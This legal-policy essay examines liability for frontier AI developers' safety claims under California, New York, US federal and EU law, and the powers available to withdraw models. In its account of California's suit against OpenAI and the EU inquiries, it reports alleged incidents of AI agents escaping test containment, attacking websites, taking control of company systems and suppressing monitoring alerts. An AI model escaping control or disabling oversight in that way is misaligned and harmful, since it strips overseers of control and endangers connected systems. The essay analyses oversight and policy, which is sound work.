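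Materiality depends on the audience. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters may not care how OpenAI isolates its test models, but a hospital deciding whether to let AI agents into its computer systems probably would. Courts also ignore puffery, the vague self-praise that no reasonable person relies on. For example, "We take safety seriously" is puffery, but "We test every model for biological risk before release" is a claim someone can check.

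*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how investors sued General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise after a self-driving Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In March 2025 a federal judge let the claims about "Level 4" proceed because an engineering body has defined that term. The judge rejected the claims about "fully driverless" because investors would have understood the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

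Frontier AI companies write their own technical definitions, called capability thresholds. If OpenAI announces that a model is below its High threshold, a court can compare that claim with OpenAI's published definition of High. The result will often be less clear than in the Cruise case, because the thresholds contain many terms that require judgement.

The Cruise case also shows how an enforcer can prove what a company knew. After the accident, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while state and federal rules required it to report what had happened. The judge compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough to support an allegation of knowing deception, although that ruling only allowed the case to continue. Incident reports under the new AI laws could serve the same purpose. They are confidential, but an attorney general or a court can obtain them.

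### The laws that cover safety statements

SB 53 bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and no large frontier developer may make one about how it implements or complies with its framework. Neither ban is limited to the documents the Act requires, so an executive's statement in an interview could break them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the Act for breaking the first ban.

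Both bans exempt a statement that the company made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), this exception was one of the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. The statement must meet both conditions, and a chief executive who sincerely repeats a test result that nobody checked has acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. The Act doesn't say who has to prove that the exception applies, though California courts usually put that burden on the party that benefits from it.

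New York's RAISE Act will penalise false safety statements from January 2027. Pao and colleagues point out that its ban also covers the risk summaries and incident reports that developers send to the state in confidence. This is useful because journalists and competitors will not see those documents and so cannot catch errors in them.

General consumer law is broader than either Act because it applies to statements about any kind of risk. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can similarly act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado,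 a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general writing.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that prohibits the conduct, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The FTC can also demand information without alleging a violation. In September 2025, it used this power to ask companies that offer companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about the products' features and negative effects. That inquiry didn't concern catastrophic risk, but the FTC could use the same power to ask a frontier developer for the evidence behind its safety claims.

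Securities law becomes more important as AI companies sell shares to the public. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, investors must prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. But under Section 11 of the Securities Act, if the document a company files to sell new shares contains a material falsehood, buyers can recover their losses without proving that the company knew it was false. The legal protection for forecasts that carry a proper warning doesn't apply to a company's first public offering.

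The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was expected to file for such an offering within weeks. Anthropic already files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A lawyer for disappointed shareholders would certainly compare the company's November 10 filing on automated AI research with the safety document it had published the day before, even though the two can be reconciled. Such suits are still rare. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from the year before.

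The EU's AI Act sets fines for giving officials misleading information in two articles, and Article 101 is the one that applies to providers of general-purpose models. It allows the European Commission to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for incorrect or incomplete answers to its requests, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main duties. Article 99, which covers misleading national authorities, has a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. False claims to the public would normally be a matter for consumer law instead.

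| Law | State of mind required | Reliance or loss required | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | None | Not when the state sues | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus restitution |
| US, FTC Act | None | No | Usually none until the company breaks an order |
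| US, Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes, when investors sue | Investors' losses |
| US, Securities Act, section 11 | None for the company selling the shares | Usually no proof of reliance | Buyers' losses |
| EU, AI Act, Article 101 | Intention or negligence | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### California v. OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit is the first big test of whether a state can treat a frontier developer's account of its safety practices as deception. In its complaint, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and contrasts the company's assurances with the events of the summer.

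| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What happened, according to the state |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It recognised its loss of control only days after the attack |
| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | Agents reached the internet and took administrator-level control of OpenAI's own systems |

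The left-hand column gives the state's paraphrases, but the case will depend on what OpenAI actually wrote, when and for whom. An assurance of constant oversight would be much harder to defend if OpenAI gave it after its staff saw the warning signs of May and July than if it gave it in 2025.

The state also relies on OpenAI's reported admission to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to the state's account, as reported by Xinhua. This looks bad, but it is not yet proof of deception. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, the list was false. If it described them as examples, or used a narrower definition of an incident, the state would have to show that readers were still misled about how common such incidents were. The state says it couldn't find out more because OpenAI answered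 its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If the state can prove that, any claim by OpenAI that it followed the framework would also be hard to defend.

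The suit's other legal basis is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community and doesn't require a false statement. The state argues tests that can spill onto the internet endanger everyone who depends on a connected computer. It can still pursue this claim if a judge decides that OpenAI's assurances were vague or true, or pursue only the deception claim if the judge finds nuisance law a poor fit for AI testing.

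The state wants court orders that stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with restitution, the profits from the alleged violations and civil penalties. The orders could matter more than the money, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes but would have to ask the judge before departing from an injunction. Headwaters Wire reports, for example, that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause on October 1.

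OpenAI's response so far is mainly about fairness. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also listed what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Neither point answers the deception claim. If OpenAI described its monitoring falsely, it doesn't help that other companies' models also misbehave. The later improvements don't make earlier statements true, though they could persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary.

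Developers other than OpenAI also face a lawsuit over such incidents. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. The groups can't collect civil penalties, and they have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can count staff time diverted to fighting an unlawful practice as such a loss.

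### Why California used older laws

SB 53 does not appear on the complaint's title page or in the news reports above, but it could still be relevant to the case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can base a claim on the breach of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI didn't follow its own framework would fit that approach well.

The older Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek court orders and profits, which SB 53's penalty clause does not, and it isn't limited to statements on particular subjects. SB 53's bans apply only to statements about catastrophic risk or about a framework, and OpenAI could argue that a remark about test environments concerned neither. The older law also has no exception for good faith, so the state could win even if OpenAI's executives honestly and reasonably believed what they said.

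That last advantage is uncomfortable because legislators added the exception to SB 53 as part of a compromise, and an attorney general can avoid it by suing over the same statement under the older law. The older law's penalties are much smaller per violation, but that may not make up for the company's loss of the exception, because nobody knows how many violations a judge will find.

At $2,500 each, 400,000 violations, or 200,000 by each of the two defendants, come to $1 billion. If the judge instead found that OpenAI had published 20 misleading documents, and counted each document once against each defendant, the maximum would be $100,000, which is less than OpenAI pays one engineer. Whether the penalties are a serious threat to OpenAI therefore depends on how the judge counts violations.

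To prove a large number of violations, the state needs evidence of who saw which statements. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeals court removed about $42 million of the original penalty because the state had not shown what sales staff told doctors in individual conversations. California would have a similar problem if it tried to count a violation for every ChatGPT user, since few of them have read a technical report on test environments. Assurances on a page that every customer sees would support a higher number. The judge must also weigh how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and how much the company owns. The penalty for each violation may therefore be well below $2,500.

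### Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, over harm to ChatGPT users, including self-harm and violence. The suit alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users the product was safe. The Next Web reports ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), so 100,000 violations could total $1 billion. It also wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, as the privacy group EPIC notes.

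Unlike California, Florida is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its Attorney General's Office wants to hold him personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". A chief executive who faces a personal judgment has a reason to check safety claims even if the company could easily afford to pay. The risk is that executives will let lawyers write everything they say about safety.

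Florida's deception claims may get past the first stage. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim under the same consumer law to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, according to the National Law Review. However, calling a consumer product "safe" is very different from making statements about the containment of experimental agents. Florida can point to customers who were harmed while using the product, but California has to explain why the public relied on, or was likely to be deceived by, statements about research most people didn't know was happening.

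### A worked example

In its February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described the model's High rating in cybersecurity as "activating the associated safeguards". Suppose California's attorney general pursued OpenAI under SB 53 over that statement.

To prove the statement false, the state would need a list of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework attached to a High rating, and records of which ones were running on the day of release. The disputed safeguard protects against deception and sabotage by the model during heavy internal use. OpenAI would defend the statement as true by arguing that the framework required this safeguard only for models with long-range autonomy, so it was not an "associated" safeguard. The company could also point to the note in the same report that explained this reading. Courts read statements in context, but a note deep in a document doesn't always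 cure a misleading introduction.

The state could show that a false statement was material by identifying a customer or official who would have acted differently had they known the truth. For example, an official might have seen no need to open an investigation after reading that the safeguards were active.

The argument would then depend on whether OpenAI had acted in good faith, and the best evidence would be dated internal messages. If safety staff had treated the safeguard as compulsory, and managers adopted the narrower reading only when it threatened the release date, OpenAI would probably lose the exception's protection. It would probably keep that protection if staff had always read the framework narrowly, even if a judge later preferred the broader reading.

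OpenAI could have avoided the problem by writing something like: "We have activated the safeguards against misuse by customers. We have not applied the safeguards for internal use, because we read our framework as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy." This statement could not have misled anyone about which protections were running. It would not protect OpenAI from the separate charge of breaking its framework, and might help the state prove that charge, because the company would have disclosed the omission.

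An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the same model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations are substitutes for a test that OpenAI doesn't have. Referring to them makes the statement much safer legally than a flat claim that the model lacked autonomy, because it could be true even if the model turned out to be highly autonomous. To challenge it, the state would need a proxy test result that suggested autonomy and that OpenAI had left out, or minutes showing that the experts had disagreed.

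### Silence, opinions and free speech

Companies can avoid false-statement liability by saying less. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to check statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which turn a general message into a claim that someone can test. They consider plain, non-technical language safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. Some of this advice would improve safety reports, since a company that tests only some of its models shouldn't write "all". But if every company followed it, outsiders would read puffery in place of some facts.

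The suit against OpenAI gives companies another reason to be cautious about disclosing safety problems, since a company that kept similar findings private would have given the state less to cite. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state also cites an OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise.

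The usual reply is that the new laws don't let companies stay silent. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If it redacts something, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The summary must be truthful, and leaving out a bad result could make it a half-truth.

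This reply works for test results on released models but poorly for near misses, because SB 53 requires companies to report only the small set of events that count as critical safety incidents. No law seems to have required OpenAI to publish either the 27 incidents it disclosed or the 50 or more it didn't. If it had published none, it would have been less exposed to a claim of misleading disclosure. Legislators could remove this disadvantage of publishing a partial list by requiring a periodic count of all losses of control.

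Good-faith exceptions also help, because they let a company report an uncertain finding without fearing a fine for an honest mistake. They help much less if the state can sue over the same report under another law that has no such exception. A legislature that wants companies to be candid could extend the exception to state lawsuits under other laws when a frontier AI law requires the statement at issue, while leaving advertisements and other voluntary statements under the ordinary rules.

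Forecasts and opinions are harder to prove false. "We believe the risk of catastrophe is low" may be wrong without being a lie, and if no catastrophe follows, nobody will know whether it was wrong. But saying "we believe" isn't a complete defence. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a speaker can be liable for an opinion if they don't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if they leave out facts about its basis and the omission makes it misleading. A company that called the risk low without mentioning that its own monitoring team had objected could be liable on the third ground. This approach lets an enforcer challenge the basis for a forecast without having to prove the forecast wrong.

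Companies may also argue that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects their safety statements. It doesn't protect false commercial speech, so the dispute is usually about what counts as commercial. Nike argued that its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories was part of a political debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed and allowed a suit under the Unfair Competition Law, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its products. The decision was 4–3, and the US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring look similar to Nike's. An executive's essay on whether AI will benefit humanity would be much more likely to be protected.

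The duty to publish is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the ban on lying. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. The company appealed. In July, CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule later that year.

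Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the company's arguments could be used against other AI transparency requirements. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling with effects far beyond AB 2013, the training-data law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a stronger justification than AB 2013 because they concern risks to public safety. If the courts still struck down the duty to publish frameworks and risk assessments, states could punish a company for lying about safety, but the company could avoid liability by publishing nothing.

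## Legal powers to restrict or withdraw a model

A model usually stays available while a state pursues a fine or a false-statement case against its developer. To keep a dangerous model away from users, a government needs one of four kinds of blocking power.

| Blocking power | Who has to make the case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer has to satisfy an agency before launch | China's filing system |
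| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | The developer judges the risk, and the state can ask a court to overrule it | California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE text, neither of which took effect |
| Order to restrict or withdraw | An agency needs the grounds its statute requires | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act |
| Injunction | The state or another plaintiff has to persuade a judge | The orders California seeks from OpenAI |

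Under an approval system, uncertainty about a model's danger keeps it off the market. Under the other three, uncertainty usually leaves it on sale.

An injunction is the only one of the four that needs no AI statute. A California judge deciding on a temporary injunction weighs how likely the state is to win at trial against the harm to each side in the meantime. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that if a statute expressly allows injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does, and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's. A judge can also restrict testing inside the company, which most release laws don't cover. But a judge has no staff to test models and depends on the evidence the two sides present.

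### Approval before release

China has run an approval system for public chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost every general chatbot. A company can't lawfully open such a service to the public until regulators accept the filing. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, when regulators cleared the first group of services.

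The company first tests its own model. It then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks and tells companies how to test for them:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the risks. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
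- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those tested.

The last test is a sensible safeguard against a model that passes by refusing everything.

By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 services, so requiring approval before release need not stop an AI industry from operating. However, the standard mainly concerns what a chatbot says, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and officials can check that with a list of questions. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control is much harder, and the Chinese test provides little evidence about either. The measures also exempt organisations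 that don't offer their model to the public in China, so a developer can use an unfiled model for its own research.

No US law requires frontier models to be approved before release. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in a 2023 framework. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

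The bill would require developers to take part in the tests and hand over what the department asks for, but it sets no pass mark. A model could do badly and still go on sale, at least until Congress adopted the permanent oversight system that the department would have to propose. A developer that deployed a model without taking part in the tests would owe at least $1 million a day. That is less than 1% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so preventing such deployments would depend on higher penalties or a court order.

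A newer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, has a similar weakness. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it in September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

Supporters of approval before release compare frontier models with medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. Opponents answer that approval would slow American developers while foreign ones continued, and would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. They also doubt that officials could judge the models. The paperwork objection is weak if the rule covers only the few companies able to train a frontier model. The doubt about officials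 is harder to answer, because regulators tested medicines and aircraft with methods that scientists had already agreed on, and scientists have not yet agreed on how to test frontier models.

### Bans on releasing a model with unreasonable risk

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have left the release decision with the developer. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred the developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

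The ban also applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that found its model too dangerous to sell could not have used it for its own research. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction as well as the penalties based on training cost.

Before it began training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that a "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, since the models might disappear. The final text exempted copies that the developer no longer controlled, which resolved most of that objection.

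The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Its author, Scott Wiener, argued that it would require the largest companies to do the testing they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wanted Congress rather than the states to make such rules, and Meta warned that developers would stop publishing model weights if they were held responsible for how others used them.

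Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a model was used in high-risk settings, instead of applying strict standards to even basic functions. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

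Newsom's objection about size cannot have been decisive on its own, since a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about settings makes sense for a tool that screens job applicants, but less sense for a model that can help design a weapon, because a malicious user can ask for that help through an ordinary chatbot.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the original version of the RAISE Act. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. As in SB 1047, deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for development and evaluation. Governor Hochul and the legislature later removed the ban through amendments that brought the Act close to SB 53, which has no such provision.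 Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for New York and California. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the ban was among its most open-ended provisions.

Without such a ban, a developer can discover that its model is dangerous, say so in its transparency report and release it anyway, if its own framework allows that. Opponents reply that "unreasonable" is as uncertain a standard as "reasonable care". Neither ban would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them.

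### The EU's procedure for withdrawing a model

The European Commission can already take a frontier model off the market. In September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the EU's AI rules, runs most of the steps in the procedure.

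| Step | What the law requires | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | None announced |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | Yes, since August 24 |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
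| Structured dialogue | Nothing, since it is optional | None announced |
| Mitigation of a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |

**Alert.** The European Commission has appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert must describe the facts and give reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, it also needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is at least 31 if all the seats are filled. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can act without one.

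So far the panel has worked more informally. It met on October 9 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, then suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel can draw on direct knowledge of the Hugging Face incident because one of its members, Hjalmar Wijk, helped investigate it.

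**Request for information.** The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the extra questions that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer about their safety duties.

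OpenAI and Anthropic at first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

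**Evaluation.** If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can have the model tested after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows testing to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects a breach.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using this power and makes it much stronger than it sounds. The Commission can demand the model's weights and the same access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the provider can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object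 that an expert lacks the required independence or skill.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. The testing doesn't seem to have been an Article 92 evaluation, since the Commission said in December that its formal action consisted only of requests for information.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access or a measure. In a dialogue about a measure, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen proceedings to seek a fine. Binding commitments are the most direct way in any of these laws to turn a company's safety promise into a legal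 obligation. The company helps write the terms, which makes agreement easier but could make them too lenient.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider, which can be fined under Article 101 if it refuses. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require the provider to mitigate a systemic risk. The article does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall, even though these are more drastic. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough.

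Another gap is that Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which sets out the duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission require steps to comply only with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The Commission could fine a provider that neglected its risk assessment, but to make the provider reduce the risk, it would have to evaluate the model or go straight to restricting it.

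The Commission can order interim measures, including blocking a model from reaching the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, and it has made an initial finding that the provider has broken the law. This power appears in the implementing regulation of July 2026 rather than in Article 93. A company might therefore argue that the Commission gave itself more power than legislators granted, since the articles it relied on authorise rules about evaluations and the procedure for fines.

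Providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* incorporates by reference. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for comments. If the matter is too urgent, it must hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then challenge the measure before the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the supporting documents.

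On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Under the July regulation, formal proceedings are a step towards a fine. The Commission can restrict a model without opening them, so a new investigation would not by itself bring a withdrawal closer.

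Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. Uuk reports that they urge the Commission in an open letter to use the full range of steps, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the EU's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

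### What happened when Italy blocked DeepSeek

National authorities have blocked chatbots under older laws. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind the service replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

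The authority could act within two days because it relied on data-protection law, which didn't require it to show that the model was dangerous. Under that law, the companies' answer was itself a reason for concern.

Italy's order against DeepSeek mostly made the company's own service harder to get. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order, but press reports at the time said that people who had installed it could keep using it and that the website was still reachable. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could run the model, and other companies could offer it from their own servers.

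The Garante had more success with OpenAI in 2023. After a similar order, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March and restored it four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The company wanted Italian customers and controlled the only copies of the model, so it had both a reason and the ability to comply.

### Published weights and internal use

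An authority can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can order the developer and hosting sites to remove them, which reduces new downloads, but existing copies keep working and anyone who has one can train away the safeguards. For open models, a blocking power therefore has to apply before publication. That favours requiring approval before release or banning release, or issuing an interim order if the authority learns about the model in time. A rule in one country still can't prevent publication in another.

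When a model is used only internally, the developer still has the only copy, but the law may not apply to it. The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its introduction also says that the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to Constantin, lawyers told Euronews that the research exemption excludes the summer's incidents from the Act.

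The Commission may disagree. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger if the company later sells the model, or one built from it, because the Act then requires the company to have assessed the risks. It is weaker for an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's. Even if the Commission won the argument, withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop its developer from using it in California.

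A legislature can close this gap by defining deployment to include the company's own use, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE text did. But it would need a narrower exception for evaluation than theirs, or the law would still not cover the stage at which the models attacked Hugging Face.

### Users who depend on the model

A sudden block also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries after ChatGPT went offline in Italy. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also looked for tools to get around the block.

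The quick recovery suggests that users could replace a chatbot fairly easily in 2023. That may not hold in 2026, when companies have built models into their products and let agents do long tasks. Cornelißen advises European project managers to treat the loss of a model as a separate business risk and to rehearse a switch to another provider. The US order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June showed how quickly such a loss can happen. An authority can reduce the damage by giving users notice or by restricting only the dangerous function.

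### Deciding without knowing the risk

Every form of this power requires someone to judge how dangerous the model is. Suppose withdrawing it for a month would cost its developer and users $2 billion, and the model might otherwise contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. Withdrawal is worth the cost if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 2 percentage points. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, so two competent regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same results.

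A narrower restriction makes the decision easier. If the authority blocked only the model's hacking functions, at a cost of $100 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic voluntarily set a similar limit when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Article 93 lets the Commission "restrict" a model as well as withdraw it, so the Commission could require this kind of limited access.

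The estimate will be worse if the authority has too few people to make it. Before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An approval agency with too few testers delays every model, including the safe ones, while an agency that has to justify a withdrawal may leave a dangerous model on the market because it can't finish evaluating it.

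## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

No US statute gives an agency the power to recall a dangerous AI model, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. Export-control law regulates the sensitive goods and technology that American companies may pass to foreigners. The controls lasted 18 days. This is the only time the US government has taken frontier models away from people already using them.

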